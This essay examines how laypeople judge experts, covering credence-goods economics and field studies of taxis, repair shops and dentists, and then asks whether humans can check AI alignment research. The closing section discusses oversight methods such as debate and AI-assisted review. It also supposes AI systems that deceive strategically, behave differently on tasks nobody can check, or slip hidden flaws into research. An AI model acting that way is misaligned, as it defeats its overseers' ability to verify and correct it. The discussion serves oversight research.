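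Huang's explanation is that some scientists are lucky in the early rounds and others then adopt the lucky scientists' mistakes. Soon everyone's estimates are so similar that the records are almost no help in telling good scientists from bad ones. When the scientists waited fifty rounds before taking advice, they became much more accurate. Having half of them choose advisers at random helped less.

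This model leaves out most of what scientists do. Huang says that a similar model by other researchers gave far more optimistic results, partly because the people in it learned more slowly whom to trust. This model still weakens Goldman's suggestion that experts can vouch for one another, since a surveyor whom all the others admire may just have been lucky early on. It doesn't weaken the case for clients keeping score themselves, because the records became a good guide to accuracy in the version without advice.

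### The king and the dairy farmer

In *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*, Wentworth doubts that money can buy good advice. He gives the example of Louis XV of France, who died of smallpox in 1774. That same year, a dairy farmer protected his wife and children from smallpox by giving them cowpox, a much milder disease. The king could have paid for any treatment in Europe, but thousands of healers claimed to have a treatment, and he couldn't tell which of them to believe. Hiring an adviser to choose a healer wouldn't have solved the problem, because he would have had the same difficulty choosing the adviser.

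The programmer and investor Paul Graham similarly argues that a car company run by people with no taste can't make beautiful cars by hiring a great designer, because they won't recognise one. Wentworth isn't sure this is true of cars, but he thinks a start-up whose founders can't program will usually produce bad software, because they can't recognise a good programmer.

One of Wentworth's readers replied that both the king and the car company could have run tests. If "beautiful" means what most people find beautiful, the company can ask a large group to vote on each designer's work. This test seems right if the company only wants to please its customers. It would work less well for dashboard controls, since people may not notice bad ones until they have driven the car for a month. Another reader thought some cars are ugly because designers also have to save fuel and protect passengers in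 a crash. If so, the company may already have a great designer.

The king could have tested treatments in a town where smallpox was spreading. Suppose that 30% of unprotected people there catch it, and that he tries a thousand useless remedies on ten people each. About 28 of the remedies will seem to protect everyone who took them. If he tries each on fifty people, probably none will. A clerk who knows nothing about medicine could count the sick. But somebody has to realise that ten people aren't enough, and as another reader pointed out, people can manipulate trials in ways a layperson wouldn't notice. The king would also have needed to include the dairy farmer's method among the treatments he tested.

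Wentworth mainly answers that tests like these reward whatever is easy to measure. A reader had suggested hiring a man who demonstrates online how easily he can open commercial locks. Wentworth agreed that this proves skill with locks, but said that locks may not be the building's weak point. The reader replied that he would spend five minutes getting the locks right and use the time he saved to worry about the windows. This is probably the best most clients can do, and it is much better than choosing at random, but they still have to notice the weak points that the test doesn't cover.

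Other readers suggested ways to recognise real experts by how they talk. One thought that experts spend a lot of time correcting popular misconceptions, while frauds tell people what they already believe. Another replied that some frauds do the opposite and sell their product as a secret the authorities are hiding. Neither had data on how well the rule works.

### Should we give up on the problem?

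Levy thinks philosophers should stop trying to solve the novice/2-expert problem. He accepts that Goldman's five kinds of evidence are relevant and that people already use them. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, make a similar observation. They say nobody has systematically studied how novices choose experts, but that research shows people consider past performance, the majority view and whether the source has a reason to be careful when they judge messages in general. They add that novices differ a lot in how well they do this.

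According to Levy, people can use this evidence only to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the main universities will trust people with degrees from them, and then the claims those people make. Someone who starts with a dishonest website can reason just as carefully and end up trusting frauds. Levy argues that to do better, novices would have to judge questions that belong to the experts, such as whether a consensus formed properly. He compares this to epistemic trespassing and thinks novices are at least as unreliable as trespassers.

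This is close to the strong version of the same-competence claim, applied to judging the checker instead of the house. The eclipse is a counterexample, since people who can't predict one can tell who did. Levy could reply that nobody is still arguing about eclipses, which is a good reply if the question is whom to believe about climate change, where well-funded groups have worked for years to confuse people. But the owner's crack appeared last week, and nobody has measured it yet. A correct prediction may settle a new private dispute like this one within a few months, even if it would be useless in an old public one.

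Levy's warning is more convincing for evidence that takes some knowledge to interpret. An owner who knows nothing about surveying can easily learn that two surveyors had the same teacher, but may not know whether that teacher's method has a weakness. The moderate version of the claim seems right here, because the owner would need to know a little about the trade.

Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik (2025) take the opposite view from Levy about the public's role, arguing that nobody has the authority of an expert unless the public regards them as one. Jamie Watson disagrees in *Expert Authority and Objectivity* (2025), saying that the public isn't equipped to settle disputes between experts. If having authority means that people ought to believe you, Watson seems to be right. Making it depend on public opinion would mean that Wichmann could have lost his authority in one evening by arguing badly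 on television, even though the evidence about nitrogen oxides wouldn't have changed.

Levy wants to make reliable experts easier to recognise, rather than give novices better advice. He compares this to what happened when towns grew and buyers no longer knew the sellers. Governments made rules and traders formed associations, so that buyers could rely on something other than a seller's personal reputation. He admits it would be hard to do the same for expert advice without giving somebody too much power.

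Campbell and colleagues propose a practical exam for bridge inspectors, which would be a small step in this direction. Surveyors could take a similar exam on houses where someone has already dug down to the foundations and found why the walls cracked.

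## What happens when the seller knows the buyer cannot check?

A surveyor who works for a firm that repairs foundations earns more if he says the foundation is sinking, and he knows the owner can't check. Economists have worked out when a seller in this position has a reason to be honest. Some have also sent undercover customers to taxi drivers, repair shops and dentists to see whether they were honest.

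Economists classify goods by when the buyer can judge them. A buyer can judge a search good, such as a door handle, before paying for it. The buyer has to use an experience good first, for example by sleeping on a mattress for a few nights. Phillip Nelson introduced these two categories in 1970, and in 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, which the buyer may be unable to judge even after using them. Their typical example was repairs.

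A single purchase can belong to all three categories. A patient can see the colour of a new filling in the mirror and feel while eating whether it fits the bite, but may never learn whether the tooth needed a filling.

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2017) describes two ways economists use the term "credence good." Some apply it to goods such as organic food, where buyers know what they want but can't tell whether they got it. Others apply it to repairs and treatments, where buyers don't know what they need. The experiments below are about the second kind.

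### Three ways to cheat

*Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) gives the example of a car with a leaking cooler, which may need a new gasket or a whole new cooler. A dishonest mechanic can replace only the gasket when the cooler is failing, replace the cooler when a gasket would have been enough, or fit a gasket and charge for a cooler.

The driver will probably find out about the first kind of cheating, because the cooler will leak again within days. After the other two, the car runs well and the driver goes home satisfied.

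Drivers sometimes ask the mechanic to put the old parts in the boot. This makes it harder for him to charge for a part he never replaced, although he could produce an old part from another car. The old parts reveal needless work only to a driver who can tell a worn part from a good one.

### When honesty pays

In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006), the economists Dulleck and Kerschbamer showed that a seller can do best by being honest even if the buyer can't diagnose the problem.

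Suppose a boiler stops working. Three times out of four, it needs a small repair that costs the heating engineer £100 in parts and time. Otherwise it needs a large repair that costs him £500. The large repair also fixes the small problem. A working boiler is worth £1,000 to the owner. Engineers publish their prices in advance. The owner can see which repair the engineer does, but not which one the boiler needs.

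| Price of small and large repair | Engineer's profit on each | What a selfish engineer does | Owner's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| £150 and £700 | £50 and £200 | Always the large repair | £300 |
| £250 and £550 | £150 and £50 | Always the small repair | £500 |
| £150 and £550 | £50 and £50 | Whichever the boiler needs | £750 |

With the third list, the engineer earns the same from either repair, so he gains nothing by lying. (Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that a seller with nothing to gain will do the right thing.)

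He also has a reason to choose a list like this. With the first list he earns £200 a job, but three times out of four he does £400 of unnecessary work. If he charged £600 and £1,000 instead, he would earn £500 from either repair and gain nothing by lying. The owner would still pay £700 on average. If there are other engineers in town, competition will push the prices down.

This works when the owner can see and prove which repair the engineer did, a condition Dulleck and Kerschbamer call verifiability. The owner doesn't have to know whether the repair was necessary, but must work out from the prices what the engineer will be tempted to do. That requires knowing roughly what each repair costs the engineer, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer admit is a very strong assumption. It also resembles the moderate version of the same-competence claim, since the owner needs to know something about the trade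 but not how to mend a boiler.

Their other condition is liability, meaning the seller has to solve the problem. Suppose the owner can't see which repair the engineer did, but the engineer has to leave the boiler working. He will do the cheapest repair that works and charge for the most expensive one. Owners will expect this and look only at the higher price, so competing engineers will end up charging one price for every repair. In this example it would be £200, the average cost of a repair. The engineer would lose £300 on each large repair and make £100 on each small one, and he would have no reason to lie about which he had done.

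The single price depends on a third condition, commitment, meaning that the buyer has the repair done by whoever diagnosed the fault. Without it, a rival could offer only small repairs at £120 each. Owners would try the rival first and go to the £200 engineer only if they needed the large repair. He would lose £300 on every job until he raised his price to £500, and the quarter of owners who needed the large repair would pay for two diagnoses. Easy second opinions can therefore do some harm here, although a client who doubts a diagnosis would usually want one.

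If neither verifiability nor liability holds, a selfish engineer will always do the small repair and charge for the large one. An owner who expects this may decide not to call an engineer.

The result also requires customers to be alike. Suppose one engineer serves a whole town and knows that some owners have old boilers, which are more likely to need the large repair. He may earn the most by offering two price lists. One includes an honest diagnosis and suits owners of newer boilers. The other offers the large repair at a reduced price, without an honest diagnosis, and suits owners who expect to need it anyway. Some of these owners will pay for a large repair when a small one would have been enough.

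### Where the model might fail

The model shows that a buyer's ignorance isn't enough to make a selfish seller cheat. But it leaves out sellers who are incompetent or diagnose carelessly, and its conditions are hard to meet. Kerschbamer and Sutter point out that a patient knows whether a headache is gone but can't easily prove it to a court. If a car breaks down a few weeks after a repair, the cause may have nothing to do with the mechanic.

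In the model, a buyer can also tell when the seller has done too little work, because the boiler stays cold. The British householders whose insulation failed its audit in 2025 had no such signal, since bad insulation can look fine for years.

Equal profits on every job may be rare too. Dulleck and Kerschbamer suggest that garages come close when they charge a standard hourly rate. But a mechanic with an empty afternoon earns more if he finds another three hours of work.

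### Taxis in Athens

Taxi rides are a good way to test for cheating, because a driver who takes a long detour is unlikely to have misjudged what the passenger needs. For *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2013), Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues had undercover passengers take 348 rides on 16 routes in Athens. The passengers in each group of three left one after another from the same place for the same destination.

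The first passenger stated only the destination, in Greek. The second, also in Greek, added that he didn't know the city and asked whether the driver knew the address. The third said the same as the second, in English. Fares follow the same rules all over Greece, so a Greek visitor would probably know how fares work even if he didn't know the route. A foreigner might know neither. Each passenger carried a GPS logger, which let the researchers measure detours and calculate the correct fare.

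Drivers took longer detours with both kinds of visitor than with locals. According to Kerschbamer and Sutter, detours made up about 5% of the distance and cost less than €1 on average. Drivers overcharged 23% of the foreigners but only 6% of the Greek speakers. The overcharge was about €3, or 25% of the fare.

These figures imply that overcharging cost the average foreigner about 69 cents a ride and the average Greek speaker about 18 cents. So passengers who seemed not to know the fares paid about 50 cents more on a €12 ride, and those who seemed not to know the way paid less than a euro extra.

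I find it more surprising that drivers charged 77% of the foreigners correctly. They would almost certainly never see these passengers again, and they kept any extra they charged. Many drivers were evidently more honest than the selfish engineer in the example.

The passengers swapped roles, so the drivers were responding to how much a passenger seemed to know. Loukas Balafoutas therefore advises buyers not to seem clueless, and suggests telling a physician that you have a doctor in the family, even if you don't. He also suggests following the route on a phone, which seems better to me because the passenger can catch a detour as well as discourage one.

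The researchers also varied whether passengers looked rich. In an earlier draft based on 174 rides, Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2011) reported that higher income seemed to lead to more cheating. In the published version, with twice as many rides, income seemed to have no effect.

### "The insurance will pay"

In another experiment, Kerschbamer, Sutter and Daniel Neururer took identical computers to 61 repair shops in Austria. They had destroyed the memory in each computer, which should take no more than half an hour to fix, and made sure nothing else was wrong. All the customers said they needed a receipt, and some said this was because their insurance would cover the cost.

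Uninsured customers paid €70.17 on average and insured customers paid €128.68, according to the University of Cologne's *Insurance causes costs of services to rise* (2016). Most of the difference came from the time billed. Among the 27 shops that stated it, the average was 33 minutes for uninsured customers and 61 minutes for insured ones, which accounts for €41 of the €58 difference. In five cases, shops also did useless extra repairs for insured customers, and those bills averaged about €200.

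Both groups of customers seemed to know equally little about computers, so a difference in knowledge doesn't explain the extra €58. The shops apparently expected insured customers to care less about the bill. When the researchers asked 15 shops why insured customers pay more, most chose this explanation.

A customer who knows nothing about computers can therefore save money just by seeming to care about the price. An insurer would want to check the bill, but it may not be worth sending an inspector to look at a €129 repair.

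Of the 61 shops, 58 fixed the computer. Customers can tell whether a computer works, so a shop that does too little is likely to get complaints.

### One patient and 180 dentists

Dentists are a harder case, because a patient without toothache has little idea whether a filling is necessary. For *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2017), Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent one man with slight decay in the enamel of a tooth to 180 randomly chosen dentists in Switzerland. Four dentists who helped with the study agreed, in line with Swiss guidelines, that he should not have a filling. Each of the 180 examined him, looked at the same X-ray and gave him a recommendation and a cost estimate.

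Fifty of the dentists, or 28%, recommended treatment the patient didn't need, at an average cost of 535 Swiss francs. They recommended between one and six fillings each, in 13 different teeth overall. A patient who always followed the dentist's advice would have lost about 149 francs per check-up on average. A needless filling can also make later decay more likely.

Some of these dentists may have been honestly mistaken. If they had all been inventing work for money, they might not have disagreed so much about which teeth to fill. Gottschalk and colleagues found that dentists with open appointments recommended more needless treatment. Each extra day of waiting for an appointment lowered the chance of such a recommendation by more than one percentage point. The researchers think dentists with time to spare are more likely to fill it with unnecessary work. That is plausible, but worse dentists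 may also attract fewer patients and so have more open appointments.

A needless filling is equally bad for the patient whether the dentist lied or made an honest mistake, but the remedies differ. Making every treatment equally profitable would remove a reason to lie, but it wouldn't help a dentist read an X-ray correctly.

### Asking a second dentist

On some visits, the patient said he had uploaded his X-ray to a website where dentists give diagnoses and was curious to compare the answers. This did not significantly change how often dentists recommended needless treatment. If some dentists sincerely believed he needed a filling, the prospect of a second opinion would give them no reason to change their minds.

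Actually getting a second opinion would have helped him much more. If one of the 50 dentists who recommended a filling had seen him first, a second dentist chosen at random would have advised against treatment about 73% of the time (130 of the other 179). If he had accepted a filling only when two dentists recommended one, his risk of needless treatment would have fallen from 28% to about 8%, and his average loss from 149 francs to about 41, plus the cost of a second check-up whenever the first dentist recommended treatment.

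This rule works well for a patient whose teeth are fine. Someone with a serious cavity might see one dentist who finds it and another who misses it, and end up with a worse tooth. Gottschalk and colleagues couldn't test how often that happens, because it would have meant leaving a patient without necessary treatment. The second dentist, like a second surveyor, shouldn't see the first one's recommendation.

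### Does reputation keep sellers honest?

A seller who wants repeat customers has a reason to treat them well, but only if they can tell when he hasn't. A patient who doesn't know that a filling was needless may recommend the dentist to friends.

The evidence from garages is mixed. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer cite an undercover study by economist Henry Schneider, in which more than half of the repairs were unnecessary. According to the taxi researchers' 2011 draft, Schneider found that concern for reputation made no difference to the service, though he couldn't rule out incompetence as a cause of the bad work. Rasch and Waibel, who also studied car repairs, report that garages have more incentive to overcharge if they care little about their reputation or are in financial trouble. Both results could be right, because customers can compare bills more easily than they can judge whether a repair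 was necessary.

Doctors in India seem to respond to incentives. Gottschalk and colleagues describe a study by Das and others that compared the same doctors in their public and private practices. The doctors did better on every measure of quality in their private clinics. A patient who checked only their qualifications would have missed the difference, because those were the same in both places.

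### Buyers who know more

If buyers lose so much through ignorance, experts should do better when they are the buyers. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention a Swiss study which found that the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than doctors and their families were. If doctors and their families had exactly the operations they needed, a quarter of everyone else's were unnecessary.

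That assumption is doubtful. Doctors may be healthier than other people, or may catch their illnesses before surgery is needed. They may also refuse some operations that would have helped them. So the comparison suggests that medical knowledge protects patients from needless surgery, but a quarter is only a rough guess at the size of the effect.

A woman's chance of a caesarean also depends partly on whether she has a doctor or a lawyer in the family, according to research that Kerschbamer and Sutter describe. They suggest that a doctor reduces the obstetrician's advantage in knowledge, while a lawyer makes it easier to hold the obstetrician liable. The lawyer may know nothing about childbirth, so if this explanation is right, a family can influence treatment without being able to judge it.

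Experiments in Chinese hospitals come closer to measuring the effect of a patient's knowledge itself. Gottschalk and colleagues report that Janet Currie and colleagues trained students to visit doctors and describe the same flu-like symptoms. Doctors prescribed antibiotics to 64% of the ordinary patients, but to only 39% of those who showed that they knew about the inappropriate use of antibiotics. Because of this training, differences in health can't easily explain the gap, though they might explain the Swiss result.

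These patients had no medical training. They knew one relevant fact, which any patient with similar symptoms could learn in a minute, and it prevented about two in five of the prescriptions. This is hard to reconcile with the strong version of the same-competence claim. But Gottschalk and colleagues point out that their patient could not have learned from any general fact of this kind whether his tooth needed a filling. To judge that, he would have had to learn to read the X-ray or find someone else who could.

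A patient may also be able to remove the doctor's financial motive. In another Chinese study that Gottschalk and colleagues describe, doctors wrote more expensive prescriptions for insured patients than for uninsured ones, but only when the doctors received a share of the money from the drugs. They had no such incentive when patients planned to buy the drugs elsewhere. Similarly, the owner of a cracked wall can tell the surveyor at the start that a different firm will do any repairs.

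## Can people check the work of AI systems that know more than they do?

A patient who doubts a dentist can get a second opinion from another dentist, but someone who asked an AI system for research that no human expert could do would have nobody comparable to ask. People who work on AI safety already argue about this problem because many of them hope to delegate alignment research, a part of their field, to AI systems.

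The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why people want to delegate AI safety research to AI systems. Making very capable AI systems safe may take an enormous amount of difficult work, and human researchers are scarce and slow. If AI systems speed up the rest of AI research while only people work on safety, they may run out of time. But people who delegate safety research still have to check whether it is any good.

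### Seven red lines

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), Wentworth expects the ignorance of people who delegate alignment research to be a bigger obstacle than any weakness in the AI. He thinks they would be like the client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some transparent. The expert can't draw them and can't get the client to see why.

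In Wentworth's main example, somebody asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. The model only produces the kind of text that usually follows such a question. A team examines the model's internals and correctly reports that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, so their boss trusts the answer. Nobody notices that the answer is unrelated to whether the plan would work. Wentworth guesses that at least 30% of the people who want to delegate alignment research would spot this mistake, but he expects real mistakes to be subtler.

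Trial and error can fix a problem that the client notices, such as a leaking roof, but Wentworth doesn't expect it to help when the client doesn't know that anything is wrong. Better displays and controls might prevent some mistakes. In a story he retells, pilots kept retracting the landing gear by accident until somebody put a little rubber wheel on its lever. But whoever designs the controls has to know the field well enough to know which mistakes to prevent.

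He advises learning more about alignment. Ideally the client would be an expert too, but he thinks partial knowledge also helps, because a boss who had thought about failures other than deception would be more likely to question the model's answer. This view is much closer to the moderate version of the same-competence claim than to the strong one.

Readers of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth's 2024 essay about flaws in household goods, objected that anyone can tell whether a chair is comfortable to sit on. Wentworth replied that he has often got a sore neck at his desk and only later worked out that the screen or chair was in the wrong position. He agreed that some properties of a chair are easy to check, and said people can easily buy those. For AI, he argued, a single property that people need to survive and can't easily check is enough to block delegation. His examples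 include whether a system is strategically deceptive and whether its idea of "dead" matches ours.

Another participant answered that strategic deception covers many behaviours, some of which people can detect. Developers who keep finding the simple kinds could change how they train their systems, or stop training them. But with the same numbers as in the example of the critic who caught 80% of the unsound houses, about 2% of the systems that passed would be deceptive. A 2% rate of hidden faults would be good for chairs, but terrible for AI systems if a single deceptive one could kill everybody. The rate could also rise if deceptive systems learned what the tests detect, as the builders learned what the critic checked.

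### Easier, but how easy?

Christiano thinks delegation can work if checking a piece of research is easier than doing it. In his 2022 exchange with Wentworth, he said this was true in nearly every field he could think of. For example, it is easier to recognise a good computer science paper than to write one, and much easier to test a new computer chip than to build it.

Several commenters thought Wentworth's 2024 essay had attacked the claim that checking is easy, rather than Christiano's claim that checking is easier than building. One of them, who largely shares Christiano's view, didn't mind missing flaws in his refrigerator unless building a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing them. Another said that Christiano doesn't think checking is generally easy, and that Christiano is good at hiring because he knows how hard it is to tell whether people are good at their jobs.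 Christiano didn't reply, and a later commenter complained about this.

Work can be easier to check than to do and still take too long to check. If some research would take 10,000 hours to do and 2,000 hours to check, a client with one free month couldn't check all of it. The client might be able to check a random tenth, which would help if the errors were spread evenly, but hardly at all if the only error were in a crucial step.

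The commenter with the refrigerator also argued that delegation makes sense even if checking is hard. Suppose people have AI systems twice as smart as themselves and need to align the next ones, which will be four times as smart. If the current systems are aligned, they can help, and if they aren't, more research by humans alone probably won't save people. This argument assumes that AI progress will continue whatever safety researchers do. If it could be slowed, people who weren't sure whether their current systems were aligned could delay building the next ones, and they would badly need a way to check.

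Other readers gave examples of hard projects whose results are easy to check. A person doesn't need to understand rockets to see that astronauts have landed on the Moon and come home. One reader suggested that President Kennedy could have offered $500 million to any American organisation that managed it. According to this reader, such a prize works if a non-expert can judge success, the reward is large and credible enough, and somebody is able to do the job.

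Wentworth gave a less encouraging example. His uncle, who is in the septic business, hired someone to write a simple app to track customers, and it was a mess. A reader pointed out that people can tell an app is slow and buggy without knowing how to code. Wentworth agreed, but said his uncle couldn't pick out a competent developer and couldn't afford to keep paying for whole apps until he found one.

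A prize would have protected the uncle because he would have paid only for an app that worked. It wouldn't protect an astronaut, who needs to know the rocket is sound before it takes off. Alignment research is more like the app if its failures are small and visible, but more like the rocket if the first serious failure is a catastrophe. The reader who proposed the prize accepted that nobody yet has a reliable test of whether an AI system is aligned.

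### Help from a second AI

In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike (2023), who was then working on alignment at OpenAI, proposed using AI systems to do some of the checking. A second AI system could search a large program for bugs, and a person could then confirm them. As with the security holes Christiano describes, confirming a flaw is much easier than finding it. Leike thinks this holds in many fields, including alignment research, though he mentions exceptions from cryptography.

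He imagines building this help in levels. Level one consists of tasks that people can judge by themselves. An assistant trained only on those tasks helps people judge level-two tasks, such as writing a whole program. Assistants trained on level-two tasks help with level three, and so on. A person might eventually judge work far beyond their own ability, as long as each assistant is trustworthy.

Leike doesn't know how to tell which level a task belongs to, and calls this a core difficulty. An AI system might learn to recognise tasks that nobody can check and behave differently on them. AI systems would also have an incentive to produce alignment proposals that look good but contain flaws that people can't find.

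He offers a reason for hope. If alignment ideas were as hard to judge as to produce, anyone who had a good one would struggle to convince people who hadn't already thought of it, which seems strange. A reviewer of Wentworth's 2023 essay made nearly the same argument. It suggests that researchers can recognise good ideas they didn't have, but those researchers already know a lot about the subject, unlike Wentworth's client. Carlsmith notes that even experts often disagree about which existing alignment research is any good.

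Leike also described a way to test whether AI assistance helps. Researchers take an answer to a real question and add a subtle flaw. They show each person either the original or the flawed version, with or without an assistant, and count how often people find the flaw. Because the researchers planted the flaw, they know what people should find even when the task is too hard to grade in the usual way. The American bridge researchers used the same method when they removed the head of a rivet.

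In an earlier experiment of this kind, people found more flaws in summaries when they could read criticisms written by an AI. A member of Leike's audience worried that an assistant might notice that somebody had altered a text but not understand what was wrong with it. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones, so people who score well might still miss flaws in real research.

### Which research can people check?

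Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. They judge some work by a number that goes up or down, such as how accurately a model predicts text. In what he calls normal science, people interpret experiments and can test an interpretation by using it to predict the next result. They can check mathematics formally, sometimes by machine. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or planning an overall strategy for AI safety, people rely on thinking and argument, and never get a result that shows whether they were right.

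He is fairly optimistic about delegating experimental alignment research, because people have a good record of evaluating experiments in physics and biology. He is more worried about conceptual research, where people have disagreed for centuries. His plan is to automate the experimental work first, then have those AI researchers run huge numbers of experiments on ways to check everything else.

Carlsmith wants AI systems that match the best human experts, so human experts would still be able to read their work. He doubts that AI help would let people judge work far above their level. A large team of untrained online workers probably couldn't evaluate new research in string theory, even if somebody divided it into small tasks and AI systems debated each point for them.

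He also points out that people rarely judge a colleague's research by itself, since they usually have good evidence that the colleague is trying to do it well. Similarly, a client who can't judge a foundation may rely on the builder's record. Such evidence is harder to get for an AI system, especially if it might be hiding its aims, so people would have to rely more on checking the research itself.

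The division is useful, but a layperson can't tell from it which research they can check. Anyone can see that a score has risen from 70 to 80, but they need some knowledge of the field to ask whether the test measures anything important or whether the model had already seen the answers.

### Experiments before 2025

In 2023, David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of several hundred difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right. Equally qualified people from other fields got 34%, although they could search the web and spent an average of more than half an hour on each question. Guessing would have given them 25%.

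The question writers were trying to stump non-experts, so these figures don't apply to science questions in general. The non-experts also had to find the answers themselves, with no explanation to examine. GPQA shows how badly clever non-experts may do when they can check an answer only by working it out again. AI systems now outscore those experts on such questions, so a person from another field who asks an AI system for an answer is in this position.

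Debate is meant to give the outsider more information for judging an answer. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers while a less capable judge decides between them. Someone in Leike's audience already did something similar. He often couldn't follow what physicists told him about quantum gravity, so he tried to get two of them to argue with each other.

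In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues tested this with human debaters. The debaters had read a story that the judge could not see, and argued over which of two answers to a question about it was correct. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, and 74% of the time when they instead questioned a single adviser. The adviser argued for the right answer in only half the cases, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) explains, so a judge who always believed the adviser would have scored 50%.

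Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters in a similar experiment in 2024. Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly after reading a debate, compared with 60% when they had only the question and the two answers.

In both experiments, the debaters could quote the story, and the judge could see that the quotations were real. The quotations worked rather like certificates, because a judge who couldn't read the story could still trust a sentence from it. But there is no comparable text to settle whether a new theory of physics is right.

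A single persuasive adviser can make people's judgments worse. *Confirmation bias* describes a 2024 experiment in which judges became less accurate with stronger advisers because they agreed with them more often, even when those advisers were just as likely to be arguing for the wrong answer.

In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models on human approval, a common way of making chatbots more helpful. People then approved the models' answers more often, but the answers were no more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about a text and 18 points on programming tasks. People had only a few minutes to check each answer, so more careful checkers might have done better.

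An increase of this size matters a lot to a client. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and the client accepts 80% of the right ones. If the client also accepts 40% of the wrong ones, an accepted answer has a 67% chance of being right. If that share rises to 64%, the chance falls to 56%, although the client feels just as sure as before.

### Debates between newer models

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate without hiding a text from the judge. They wrote 100 pairs of claims, each with one true and one false claim, on ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. The claims in one pair differ on whether American policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research.

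A judge chose one of two claims, read a debate and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, argued opposite sides, with three turns of up to 100 words each. In another condition, the judge questioned a single copy, which argued for the true claim in half the cases. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic, for example, that supersonic aircraft had never existed. In all, 507 people took part in five experiments.

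| What the judges did | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Questioned a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate, then decided by a weighted group vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helps people correct their beliefs. The improvement in the first row is unlikely to be luck, but it only took the judges from below the 50% they would get by tossing a coin to slightly above it. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. If 92 people tossed coins, at least 53 would be right about 9% of the time.

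The comparison with a single adviser is also uncertain. Judges who read a debate finished about nine points ahead of those with a single adviser, but a gap that large could easily be chance with groups of roughly this size. Carro and colleagues say the benefit carries over to related questions, but their own statistical test gives no reason to think the rise in the third row is more than chance.

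The group vote is the most encouraging result, and it offers some support for Aristotle's view that many judges can do better than one. Judges who felt very sure after a debate were also more likely to be right, so a client could act on the cases where judges are very sure and send the others to somebody who knows more.

Discussion has risks that a vote avoids. In panels of similar judges, a minority that started out right abandoned its answer more often than a minority that started out wrong corrected its own, even when the judges who were right had been more confident. In panels of varied judges, the pattern reversed.

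The researchers also used AI models as judges. These models knew far more about the topics than the human judges, and debate helped them less consistently. GPT-5.2's score rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall may be due to chance. A judge who already knows most of the answers has less to learn from a debate and can still be talked out of a correct answer. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Elasky and others, which found that debate without a hidden text helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

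So a judge may benefit from debaters who know more, but perhaps only up to a point. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system, but in all four games oversight succeeded less often as the system grew stronger.

### Two papers written by agents

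In these experiments, people choose between two short answers. But someone who delegates research gets back a long paper, and any claim in it might be wrong or unimportant.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, on questions from two papers. One question was how the personalities of language models are structured and how people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the human researchers' findings.

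Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing power for experiments. Afterwards, an author of each original paper reviewed the agent's paper as if for a leading conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personalities scored 2 and the one on changed data scored 1. Both scores mean rejection, and both reviewers were confident.

The agents did the engineering well. They fixed broken computing equipment and ran hundreds of experiments, and their literature searches impressed the reviewers. Their early ideas resembled those of the human researchers, but they gave up good ideas after small, weak tests. The agent working on changed data tried a few signals, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no working signal existed. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

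Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make their papers look better. The agents even dropped attractive claims that their experiments contradicted. So a check for dishonesty would probably have passed both papers, as it passed the language model in Wentworth's example.

The reviewers may have been too harsh, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and each had already answered the question in his own way. The core members of the team also say they were sceptical of rapid self-improvement by AI before they began. The team repeated one of the projects with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw similar failures. But two research questions are a very small sample, and the team plans to test newer models.

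### Would a non-expert have rejected them?

No layperson judged the papers, but they had faults that a layperson could have found. Both papers ran onto a tenth page when the conference allowed nine, which would have been enough to reject them. The paper on personalities had no figures in its main text, compared with 15 in the human researchers' version, and it cited 16 works, compared with 52 in theirs. Both reviewers found the writing very hard to follow, even after the team asked the agents to make it clearer.

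A client could also have read the agents' own reports. By the original deadline, both agents had rated their papers a "Weak Reject". A separate AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. A non-expert who took these verdicts seriously would probably have rejected both papers.

They might not have taken them seriously, though, because another AI reviewing tool had recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents mentioned this in their final reports as important context. The client would then have had the same problem as the homeowner with two surveyors, and would have needed to know that this tool was the most lenient of those the agents used.

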